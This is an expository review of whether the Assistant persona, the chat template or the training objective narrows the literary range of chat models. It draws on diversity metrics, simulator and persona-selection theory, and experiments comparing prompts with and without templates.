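# Does the assistant persona narrow the literary voice of chat models?

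## The narrowing to be explained and three possible causes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, the kind people talk to in products such as ChatGPT. Chat models follow instructions far better than base models do, but their outputs vary less. In fiction and verse, a chat model's answers to the same request tend to resemble one another in subject, structure and style. Researchers have offered several explanations. One is that the narrowing comes from the helpful character in which a chat model always answers. A rival explanation is that the training itself may concentrate a model on a few favoured outputs, whichever character is speaking.

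West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with four chat models built on it, at two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters). Most of the tasks were not literary. In one, they asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The chat models answered "7" far too often. On the chi-squared statistic, which measures distance from an even spread, they scored at least roughly ten times worse than the base model. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have increased an existing bias. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, did not remove this bias in the smaller models. In rock-paper-scissors, against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its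 next move, the larger base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, while Meta's own chat version lost 50 more than it won.

For the poetry test, West and Potts had the large base model and two of the chat models each write five four-line poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Crowd workers made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or simply which they preferred. On every topic, the base model wrote the poem judged most original but not the one judged most pleasant. The test covered only sixty poems, and choosing only the best poem favors a model of uneven quality. The text of the poems is stronger evidence of narrowing. One chat model's five coffee poems all contain the words "lifting fog", and its five sleep poems all open with "softly". The base model's coffee poems include one about receptors in the brain and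 another with poison in the cup.

Grammar shifts as well. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) collected 12,000 English texts of several kinds, including fiction, and had six models continue roughly the first 500 words of each. Two of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which exists only as a chat model. The other four were Llama 3 at two sizes, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one (another name for a chat model). The researchers then counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in every continuation, using a list developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. The instruction-tuned models wrote present participial clauses, as in "she crossed the yard, wiping her hands", at two to five times the human rate. They used nominalizations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction", at one and a half to two times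 the human rate. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human habits. The chat models differed from human writing even though the prompt told them to keep the passage's style, tone and diction.

Using only the 66 counts, a statistical classifier picked the right source out of seven (one human, six models) 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model. Each family of chat models therefore has something like a house style. But these figures are mostly average rates, and a shift in the average doesn't by itself show a loss of range. A writer could move away from ordinary human grammar and still vary as much as before.

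Neither comparison of base models with chat models shows what causes the change, because the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the format of the prompt and the character who answers all differ at once. West and Potts gave the base model their instruction as bare text but gave it to the chat models inside a chat format. Meta's version also got an opening line that described it as an expert at following human instructions. Reinhart and colleagues gave the base models only the passage, but gave the chat models an instruction as well.

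### How a base model becomes a chat model

Post-training usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example conversations in which an assistant answers well and train the model to predict the assistant's words, much as it earlier learned to predict other text. Preference optimization comes next. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

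The open model family Olmo 3 shows how much less data post-training uses than pretraining. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that its base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text. The version for ordinary chat was then trained on some 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs, followed by an RL stage with about 105,000 prompts. Despite using less data, post-training determines how the model writes when nobody specifies a style.

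Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The sequence looks like a conversation because software wraps the prompt in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens and role labels, before the model reads it. Without the template, a model given the request "Write a short story about a ferry's last crossing" receives only those words. A base model continues them as a document containing them might continue. The continuation could be a story, but it could equally be "Maximum 800 words. Entries close on 1 May", since such requests often appear in contest notices. Someone who wants fiction from a base model does better to supply a title and a first line, and the model then continues in the style of that line.

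A template places the same request inside a longer string. The string starts with a system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", between markers that open and close it. The user's turn comes next, with the request between its own pair of markers. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts writing there, so anything it writes, including a story, is text in the assistant's turn.

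The markers affect a model's answers only because training ties each one to a particular way of answering. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models made from the same base model, each with a different set of markers, and warns that using the wrong set makes a model perform drastically worse. The Assistant is the character whose turns the model has learned to write in this way, as distinct from the model itself. A persona is any character or speaker a model can write as, including the Assistant, and a persona prompt is an instruction to write as a named or described persona. In Hugging Face's example, a system message tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate, and it does so within the assistant's turn.

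### Voice, narrator and author

Voice here means the recognizable manner of a text: its diction, syntax and rhythm, its attitude, and its distance from what it tells. The narrator is the speaker who tells a story. The author is whoever invents that speaker. Suppose that a novelist called Joan Petrie writes two stories about a sinking ferry. A retired harbour inspector tells one of them:

> The vessel left at 6.40. I had advised against it, in writing, on two occasions.

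A girl of nine tells the other:

> Dad said the boat was fine so it was fine, and I got the window seat, and then the window was wet on the wrong side.

The two narrators are easy to tell apart. The inspector gives times, protects himself from blame, and speaks in short, abrupt sentences. The girl joins everything with "and" and doesn't understand what she is seeing. But a reader who knew Petrie's work might recognize the author in both, because neither narrator mentions that the ferry is sinking. Leaving the reader to work out the disaster is Petrie's habit rather than a trait of either narrator.

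A chat model could lose range at either level. If the narrators lose range, every story has much the same speaker, perhaps a composed and sympathetic third-person observer. If the author loses range, the speakers may differ on the surface, with an inspector in one story and a child in another, but the author still spells out the same things, places the turn at the same moment, and offers the same consolation in the last paragraph. This second kind of loss is easy to miss, because counts of contractions, pronouns and sentence lengths would show only that the two narrators are very different.

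Unlike stories from other language models, a chat model's story has two possible authors, the model and the Assistant. The model produces the words, but the story appears in the Assistant's turn. On one theory, the model can play any number of characters, and the Assistant is the one that training made the default. The Assistant would then be the author of every story the chat model writes, and it would have invented the inspector and the girl.

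### The three claims and what each predicts

The format claim is that the chat template causes the narrowing. On this view, the markers around the request trigger the narrow voice while the model writes. The model still has its wider range, and a plain-text prompt without the markers would bring it back.

According to the persona claim, training taught the model one character, the Assistant, and that character writes the fiction whatever the format. The chat template cues the Assistant, but a request for a story without the template may be enough to cue it too, since people often ask assistants for stories.

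The optimization claim is that training shifts more and more of the model's probability onto outputs that score higher under the training objective and data, whichever character is speaking. West and Potts give a reason to take this seriously. In their poetry contests, annotators tended to prefer pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not original ones (−0.08). If the ratings used in training follow the same pattern, they would make odd poems less likely, whichever character is writing. The figures come from only four topics, so this evidence is only suggestive.

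Three kinds of experiment bear on the dispute, and the claims lead one to expect different results from them.

| | Remove the template | Assign another persona | Train further, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format claim | Range returns, to something near the base model's | Little change while the template stays in place | Little further narrowing once the model has learned the template |
| Persona claim | Stories stay narrow wherever the Assistant still answers | Voice changes with the character, and range widens across characters | Narrowing only as far as training sharpens the one character |
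| Optimization claim | Stories stay narrow | Each character's stories cluster as tightly as the Assistant's | Narrowing continues, by an amount that depends on objective and data |

Removing the template tests the format claim well. It does much less to separate the persona claim from the optimization claim, because both are consistent with stories that stay narrow when the model is prompted with plain text.

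Results from persona prompts are hard to interpret, even though such prompts seem the natural way to separate those two. If a chat model told to write as the harbour inspector still sounds like a chat model, a defender of the persona claim can reply that the Assistant wrote the piece while imitating an inspector. It helps to collect many stories for each character and compare how much they vary between characters and within each one. If the inspector's ten stories differ sharply from the girl's ten, the assigned character governs at least some of the voice. If the inspector's ten are nearly interchangeable, something is also narrowing the output within a character. A model could easily show both patterns.

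Further training under an unchanged prompt keeps the format constant, unlike the comparisons of base models with chat models above. The character can still vary, since each stage may also make the Assistant more distinct. West and Potts report a small example, though it involves numbers rather than stories. Three of their chat models come from different stages of one training recipe and share a prompt format. When asked for a single number, the model that had only SFT leaned least toward "7".

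The three claims are compatible. The persona is itself a product of optimization, since SFT on the Assistant's turns installs it and preference optimization and RL then refine it. The template has its effect only because training attached the markers to that character. A single model could therefore have a character that optimization made narrow, a template that reliably calls it up, and a general pull toward safe phrasing that would affect any other character too. The right remedy depends on which cause matters most. If the template is mainly responsible, a writer can get the range back by dropping it. If the persona is, another character might be enough, or training data in which many different people write. If the objective itself concentrates the output, these changes will do little until developers change how they train.

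### How researchers measure variety

To compare experiments, researchers need a number for how much a set of stories varies, and most start with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so that texts similar in some respect are close together. The model's training determines which kind of similarity this is, and much of what follows depends on it.

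The simplest measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the outputs for one prompt. Karouzos and colleagues compute it for $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$ as

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, so $D$ is about 0 when all the outputs mean the same thing and about 1 when no two are related in meaning.

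Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different measure over from ecology, where biologists ask how many species a population effectively contains. Their recipe starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. Dividing that table by the number of outputs $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ add up to 1, like shares of a population. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

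$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score can be read as the effective number of distinct outputs, from 1 when all are the same to $n$ when all are unrelated. Its advantage over the average distance is that it grows in proportion to the number of distinct kinds. If a large set of outputs divides evenly into two, four or eight unrelated kinds, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. The score can't exceed the number of outputs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that number.

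Style variance measures how much stories differ in the way they are written. Researchers embed each story with a model built to ignore content, then calculate the average squared distance of the embeddings from their centre. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) express the result as a multiple of the variance among human stories.

Petrie's narrators can show how the measures can give different results. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that a semantic embedding gives two stories a similarity of 1 if they share a subject and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that a style embedding has a single axis, with the inspector at 0 and the girl at 1. Here are three sets of four stories.

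| Set of four stories | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Style variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry and bakery, each told once by the inspector and once by the girl | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Four different subjects, all told by the inspector | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| The ferry only, told twice by the inspector and twice by the girl | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The four stories in the top row form six pairs. Two pairs share a subject and have distance 0, and the other four have distance 1, so the mean distance is 4/6. The similarity table splits into two equal blocks. Its eigenvalues, divided by the number of stories, are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the exponential of their entropy, the Vendi score, is 2. By both measures the middle row is as varied as a set of four stories can be, even though one man tells all of them.

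On story prompts with sixteen outputs each, Karouzos and colleagues found a mean distance of 0.540 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.202 for the finished chat model. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but this is not independent evidence, since both measures use the same embeddings. Li and colleagues measured style variance by having a larger Olmo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. They found about six times the human variance in the base model and about half the human variance in the final chat model. Because variance squares distances, half the human variance is still about 70% of the typical human spread. The base model's variance is also so far above the human level that it is a poor standard of good writing for a chat model to return to.

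As researchers usually compute them, mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score reflect topic much more than voice. Both can be computed on any embedding, but the usual choice is all-mpnet-base-v2, which *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, classes as a semantic model, trained for general similarity of meaning. A case study in *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool for measuring variety, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The mean semantic distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine ones. With a style embedding, the figures were 0.348 and 0.089, a fourfold difference that the semantic scores alone would have hidden. The shared topics fixed much of the essays' semantic spread in advance, so the near tie in meaning may not carry over to twenty stories from one prompt.

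Style embeddings also have faults, mostly because style is hard to separate from subject. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that a model trained to recognize authors may learn what they write about instead of how they write. They reduced the problem by controlling for the conversation each text came from. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, went further and had GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases that differ in one of 40 style features, such as contractions, formal tone or the active voice. Li and colleagues use the embedding trained on these pairs.

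Patel and colleagues also ran a deliberately hard test, in which an embedding has to place a sentence closer to one in the same style than to one with the same content. A general-purpose language model succeeded 5% of the time, and StyleDistance 29%. StyleDistance reached 72% on formality alone. This is a real improvement, but some of the measured style variance will still reflect differences in subject.

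The 40 features also cover only part of voice. They include sarcasm, humour and the choice between first and third person, so a style embedding should easily distinguish the inspector from the girl. None of them covers what a narrator leaves unsaid, or an author's habit of leaving it unsaid in every story.

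## The theory that a chat model plays one character among many

The persona claim depends on the theory that a language model can play many characters and that post-training made the Assistant the default. Three essays and a paper developed the idea between 2022 and 2026. None of them is mainly about fiction, so inferring a narrow literary voice from the theory takes several further steps.

### How the theory developed

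The pseudonymous writer janus set out the basic idea in *Simulators*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in September 2022. The essay grew out of long experience with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Janus compared GPT-3 to the laws of physics, while many people at the time described such models as agents with goals or as oracles that try to answer questions correctly. Physical laws govern everything a person does but don't have that person's goals. Likewise, a base model produces text in which characters have goals that are not the model's own. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. If a voice belongs to a simulacrum, no single text can show the full range of voices a base model can produce.

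Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explained how a base model comes to play a particular part. A developer can make a simple chatbot by starting the prompt with a description of a character and a sample conversation. The most likely continuation is then whatever someone who fits the description would say. Unlike a stage actor, who chooses a role in advance, the model has a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far, and this distribution changes as the text grows.

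Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate the theory with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to "think of" an object doesn't settle on one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier reply. Stories should work the same way. A base model that continues one opening twice might produce a harbour inspector the first time and a girl the second, so researchers need many stories from one prompt to see how widely they vary. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that a base model has no "true authentic voice". However, they confined their argument to base models and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after fine-tuning, which chat models have undergone.

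In 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published *the void*, an essay about the Assistant character. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, developers were asking a network to predict a helpful AI assistant when its training text contained none. The system message and the training that followed constrained the character only lightly, and more of it emerged as text about AI assistants entered the training data of later models. The character may be underspecified in fiction, since thousands of polite answers about tax forms and recipes give little indication of how the Assistant would tell a story. The stories that earlier chatbots wrote are an obvious place for a model to learn this. Janus, commenting under nostalgebraist's essay, argued that the traces of earlier language models in training text influence new ones more than any particular discussion of AI does.

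*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the theory. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chat models. They claim no originality for the basic idea, but they state it more formally. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. Post-training then updates that distribution, using each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like and shifting weight toward characters who would have given that answer. The result is still a distribution, so the context can shift the character within a conversation. They don't hold that the Assistant is one coherent character, or that a model always stays in character.

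Some evidence for this theory comes from fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names starts answering other questions as if it were the 19th century. Other evidence comes from inside the models, such as a direction in their activations called the Assistant Axis, which exists even before post-training, but none of the evidence concerns the style of stories.

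### The sum over speakers

The theory has a compact mathematical form. Let $c$ be the context (everything before the text), $x$ the text and $s$ a possible speaker. Then

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(x \mid s, c).$$

The first factor is the speaker's weight, or how likely that speaker is in this context. The second is how likely that speaker would be to write this text. Voice affects the second factor, because a speaker here includes a manner of writing. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) counts writing style as part of a simulacrum, along with background and personal situation.

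As the story goes on, each new phrase changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid c, x) \propto P(s \mid c)\,P(x \mid s, c).$$

Suppose a story's title leaves the inspector and the girl equally likely to be the narrator, and the story opens with "I had advised against it, in writing". If the inspector is fifty times as likely as the girl to write that, the probability that he is the narrator rises from 50% to 98%, and the rest of the story will almost certainly be in his voice.

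Any probability distribution over texts can take this form, so the formula alone is not a claim about language models. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its speakers explicitly. The theory becomes testable only if we also assume that the speakers are recognizable, with habits that persist from one text to another, and that post-training mainly changes the first factor.

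An example with invented numbers shows why the second addition matters. Suppose a model has only three possible speakers for the ferry story, and let average sentence length stand in for voice. In the base model, the inspector's stories average 8 words a sentence, the Assistant's 16 and the girl's 24. Each speaker's stories also vary around that speaker's average, with a variance of 4. If speaker $s$ has weight $w_s$, mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all stories, the total variance is

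$$\sum_s w_s\,\sigma_s^2 + \sum_s w_s\,(\mu_s - \mu)^2.$$

The left-hand sum is the variation within speakers, and the right-hand sum is the variation between them. For the base model, these are 4 and 57.6. The standard deviation is the square root of their total and measures the spread in units of words.

| | Inspector | Assistant | Girl | Spread of all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45%, 8 words | 10%, 16 words | 45%, 24 words | 7.8 words |
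| Training moves the weight to the Assistant | 2%, 8 words | 96%, 16 words | 2%, 24 words | 2.6 words |
| Training changes how the speakers write | 45%, 14 words | 10%, 16 words | 45%, 18 words | 2.6 words |

When the weight moves to the Assistant, the spread falls by two thirds, even though every speaker writes as before. Someone who asks for ten stories now has about a two in three chance of getting all ten from the Assistant. In the bottom row, the weights keep their original values, but the inspector and the girl both move toward the middle, and each speaker's variance falls from 4 to 3. The spread is then the same, to one decimal place, as when the weight moves to the Assistant.

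The total spread therefore can't show which kind of change took place, but a prompt that reliably calls up the girl would. She would still write 24 words to a sentence if training had only moved the weight between speakers, but 18 if it had changed the speakers themselves. The persona claim is mainly about the weight, while the optimization claim also requires changes in the speakers.

Shifting the weight to the Assistant doesn't take much evidence. In the example, eight training answers would be enough to raise the odds of the Assistant against the other two speakers from 1:9 to 24:1, if each answer were twice as likely to come from the Assistant as from either of the others. Post-training can use millions of answers. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger made a similar point in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, using a hypothetical model with a good persona and a bad one. He guessed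 that discussion of AI misbehaviour in the pretraining text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits (one bit doubles the odds), while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure.

But real training only loosely resembles Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version too strong for the evidence. The examples also have to be relevant. Training on millions of answers to practical questions may determine which character the model plays when it answers such questions, but not which one it plays when it writes fiction.

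### From playing the Assistant to sounding like it

The persona claim needs an argument that leads from the theory to the prose. It can be set out in five steps:

1. In the assistant's turn, the model writes as the Assistant.
2. A story that a user asks for appears in the assistant's turn.
3. So the Assistant writes the story.
4. Writers leave their own manner in a story, even when they invent a narrator.
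5. So the story sounds like the Assistant, and because the Assistant writes all the stories, they sound alike.

The first step is the core of the persona selection model, and Marks and colleagues claim only that it usually holds. In one exception they give, Claude Opus 4.5 received the user message "{prompt}" and replied with many lines of Python code. Such a string often appears in programs that call a chat model, and the model apparently continued one of those programs. The second step is true by the design of the chat template. The fourth is reasonable for most human authors, although they differ in how much of themselves they leave in their writing.

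The third step is weak because words can appear in the Assistant's turn without being in the Assistant's voice. If a user asks for an ode by Keats, the ode that appears there is in Keats's voice. A new story isn't a recitation, but pretraining text contains many pages on which one person introduces a story and another person's prose follows, so a model has had ample opportunity to learn that the speaker can change at that point.

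### Who writes the story

There are at least three accounts of what happens when a user asks a chat model for a story. Suppose the user asks for a story about a ferry's last crossing, told by a nine-year-old girl.

On one account the Assistant narrates. It tells the story in its own voice and the girl is a costume. An invented example might begin:

> I was nine that winter, and I didn't yet know that some crossings only go one way.

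The sentence is calm and wise, and it doesn't sound like a nine-year-old. If chat models usually write like this, their narrators will resemble the Assistant whatever their age or trade, and a good style embedding should detect the resemblance.

The Assistant may also act as an author who invents a narrator:

> The boat went sideways and my juice went sideways and Dad held my hand really tight, and that was how I knew he loved me.

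The syntax is convincingly a child's. But the last clause explains a gesture that Joan Petrie, the invented novelist with the two ferry stories, would have left unexplained. The Assistant's inspector might also explain a gesture at that point, though in an official's clipped sentences. Style measures easily miss this kind of similarity.

Language models may keep track of an author behind the characters in a story. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a short narrative about Linda, who asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. They argue that writing this continuation requires modeling what Linda and David believe and want, as well as the story's implicit author. They infer this from the task, since the example doesn't measure anything inside the network.

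With an author $a$ and a narrator $n$, the sum over speakers becomes a double sum:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c) \sum_n P(n \mid a, c)\,P(x \mid n, a, c).$$

If the Assistant narrates, the narrator and the author are the same character. If the model invents a narrator, the author is almost always still the Assistant. The range of the prose then depends on how many kinds of narrator the model invents and how far the text follows the narrator's voice instead of the author's.

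Another possibility is that the Assistant doesn't write the story. Once the turn contains a title and an opening sentence, the context looks like a page of fiction, and the most likely author of the next sentence may be one of the many human writers in the pretraining data. The Assistant would write only the introduction, such as "Here's a story about a ferry", and perhaps a closing offer to change the ending. The story could then have the range of human fiction. If it were still narrow, the cause would have to be something other than the Assistant, most likely the effect of training on the second factor.

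Chat models can write without the Assistant persona. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file. It wrote no poem, so the example shows only that the Assistant isn't always present.

Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's traits can spread beyond its own turn. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words, yet it gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many pairs of tasks, while the base model typically gave each outcome about half the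 probability. One explanation that Marks and colleagues consider is "persona leakage", in which training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. If style spreads as preferences seem to, a story could sound like the Assistant even when the model isn't writing as the Assistant. This is conjecture, because the experiment tested only which task the model favoured.

The study of grammar by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the view that the Assistant is absent. Their chat models had to continue a long passage written by a human. If a model's predictions are a weighted sum over possible speakers, that passage should put nearly all the weight on someone who writes like that human. The chat models kept their own grammatical habits anyway. Either the Assistant's weight was so great that the passage couldn't shift it, or training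 had changed how the model writes whichever character it plays.

### Reports from people who wrote with base models

Before researchers ran controlled comparisons, the main evidence that post-training narrows fiction came from people who had written a great deal with base models. Like case reports in medicine, their accounts can establish that something happens and suggest a cause, but they can't show how common it is or rule out other causes.

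Janus is the best-known firsthand source. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, a former housemate's introduction to a collection of janus's essays, describes the hundreds of hours janus spent with GPT-3, first through a text-adventure game and later through direct access to the model. Janus built a tool called Loom, which generates several continuations of a text and lets the user choose which to pursue, and used it to make experimental fiction. One piece moves from historical quotations to invented ones from the future. Janus's essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* examined how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings determine the reward, makes a model's outputs less diverse. The *Preface* comes close to the persona claim when it describes RLHF as developers rewarding models for acting out stable, coherent personalities.

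Its author also recalls that people in janus's house found it fairly hard to get the GPT-4 base model to play a truly helpful assistant for long. That fits the idea that the Assistant is a minor character before post-training.

Gwern, an essayist who published fiction written with GPT-3 in 2020, gives a similar account but blames a different cause. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern says those early samples still read well, even though GPT-4 had far surpassed GPT-3 in areas such as programming. Gwern also says GPT-4-base is very different from the chat version, and describes chat models' prose as relentlessly punchy, with a "chipper clever tone" and one contrast after another. Gwern attributes this to RLHF and deliberate tuning for commercial use, and suspects that developers also told the models not to imitate living authors.

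One of Gwern's examples is hard to reconcile with the persona claim. ChatGPT struggled to write unrhymed poems even when users asked for them, though a helpful character should comply with such a request. Gwern attributes this to RLHF interacting with the way models split words into tokens, to a preference for rhyme among the people who rated poems, or to both. West and Potts's annotators similarly preferred pleasant poems. A defender of the persona claim could answer that the Assistant is the kind of amateur who thinks a poem should rhyme, but that reply fits the character to the evidence after the fact.

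Both witnesses selected what they published. Janus chose among branches at every step, so some of the range in the finished work is janus's own. Neither compared base and chat models blind, with the same prompts and the same amount of selection. They also wrote about GPT-3, GPT-4 and the early ChatGPT models, which are now several generations old. Their reports are good evidence that skilled users could get striking fiction from base models, but weak evidence about how a typical base-model story compares with a typical chat-model story. They also don't show whether a narrow character or a narrow objective is responsible, since RLHF could produce either.

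### Objections to the theory

One objection is that post-training changes a network's weights, so it could create a way of writing that no speaker in the pretraining data had, rather than just select a speaker. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training teaches new things, such as the syntax a model uses to call software tools, and treat these as facts the model learns about the Assistant. They also report that chat models have some internal features that their base models lack, though these made up less than 1% of features in one study. They cite conflicting evidence on how much training can add. Small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, while other models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes.

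The main argument that post-training reuses an existing character is that this is easier than building a new one. Nearly all post-training examples are conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given the answers, and a base model can already imitate such people. This argument is convincing for a chat model's general personality but less so for its prose. Few human writers are likely to use participial clauses at several times the ordinary rate, so it seems more likely that training created or exaggerated such a style than that it found the style in the base model. This is still compatible with the persona claim, which is only that one character writes the fiction, wherever that character came from. A change that affected every speaker alike would be harder to reconcile with the claim.

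David Krueger, another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, raises a related doubt. He thinks post-training seems to concentrate a model on a default persona, but that some personas may also bias the model toward simulating them and influence how it plays others. If so, describing the model as a neutral simulator would become less accurate as training continues.

A further difficulty is that Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their model is. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) that wears the Assistant as a mask. Most of this debate is about goals, and a story can be dull without a hidden agent behind it. Even on the operating-system view, they allow that training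 may add something like a filter through which all simulated text passes. This more modest possibility matters most for fiction. Their example is a model trained never to produce sexual content. If raters consistently marked down bleak endings, a similar filter might turn every story toward consolation, whether the inspector or the girl was telling it. The optimization claim would then hold even though the model was still mostly playing characters.

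Marks and colleagues have the impression that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. They expect that much larger post-training could eventually make chat models less persona-like.

The theory can also be made to fit many results after the fact. Its proponents can explain a flat story by saying that the Assistant is a flat writer, and a vivid one by saying that the Assistant was playing someone vivid. Marks and colleagues concede that it is often hard to judge whether a given behaviour supports their view. Researchers can address this by making predictions in advance, for example that the girl's stories will still have 24-word sentences when a prompt gets the model to play her.

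Finally, even if the Assistant writes every story, one character can have many voices. Kind (2025) points out in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people who improvise on stage or switch between dialects speak as several characters through a single body. Petrie is one person, and she wrote both the inspector and the girl. If the Assistant were similarly versatile, having a single author would do little to reduce the variety of narrators. So the argument also needs the premise that the Assistant is a limited writer, which doesn't follow from its being a helpful character.

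The best support for this premise is nostalgebraist's point that developers left much of the character unspecified. When a model has to infer how an AI assistant writes fiction, recent text offers plenty of examples, many of them earlier chatbots' stories and people's complaints about them. The model may then predict that the Assistant writes worse than the model can. In that case, a prompt that describes the Assistant as an accomplished novelist should improve the stories without any change to the weights.

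## Experiments that remove the chat template

The simplest test of the format claim is to send the same chat model the same request with and without its chat template, and compare how much the answers vary. If the claim is right, the answers without the template should vary nearly as much as the base model's.

### Stories with and without the template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Price of Format*, using nine tasks and five chat models of modest size from the Llama, Tulu, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. In three of the tasks, the model continued the opening of a story, such as one in which the moon is a giant egg that has started to hatch. The openings came from WritingPrompts, a collection of premises from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, and from ROCStory and Story Cloze, which contain very short stories about everyday events. Two tasks used general questions.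 In another, CommonGen, the model wrote a sentence using given words such as "hay", "eat" and "horse". The last three tasks asked for a news item, a travel recommendation and a book.

For the stories, the questions and CommonGen, the researchers collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts and calculated the answers' semantic diversity. The story scores were as follows.

| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, bare | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare | Story Cloze, template | Story Cloze, bare |
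|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.328 | 0.420 | 0.192 | 0.385 | 0.202 | 0.379 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.392 | 0.555 | 0.398 | 0.512 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.313 | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.374 | 0.179 | 0.370 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.370 | 0.482 | 0.211 | 0.467 | 0.194 | 0.388 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.355 | 0.456 | 0.260 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.367 |

Without the chat template, the models wrote more varied stories in all fifteen comparisons, and Llama's diversity score on ROCStory doubled. Across all nine tasks, the output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. One exception was Llama's score on CommonGen, which was 0.288 with the template and 0.269 without it. A sentence about a horse eating hay can't change subject much, so there is less variety for a template to suppress, but the other four models still varied more without theirs. The other three exceptions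 were on news, travel and books. The gap also persisted across model sizes in a newer Qwen family.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the template. On both WritingPrompts and Story Cloze, Tulu's stories were more varied with the template than any other model's were without it. This Tulu model had only supervised fine-tuning. The five models differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that training largely determines how varied a model's stories are.

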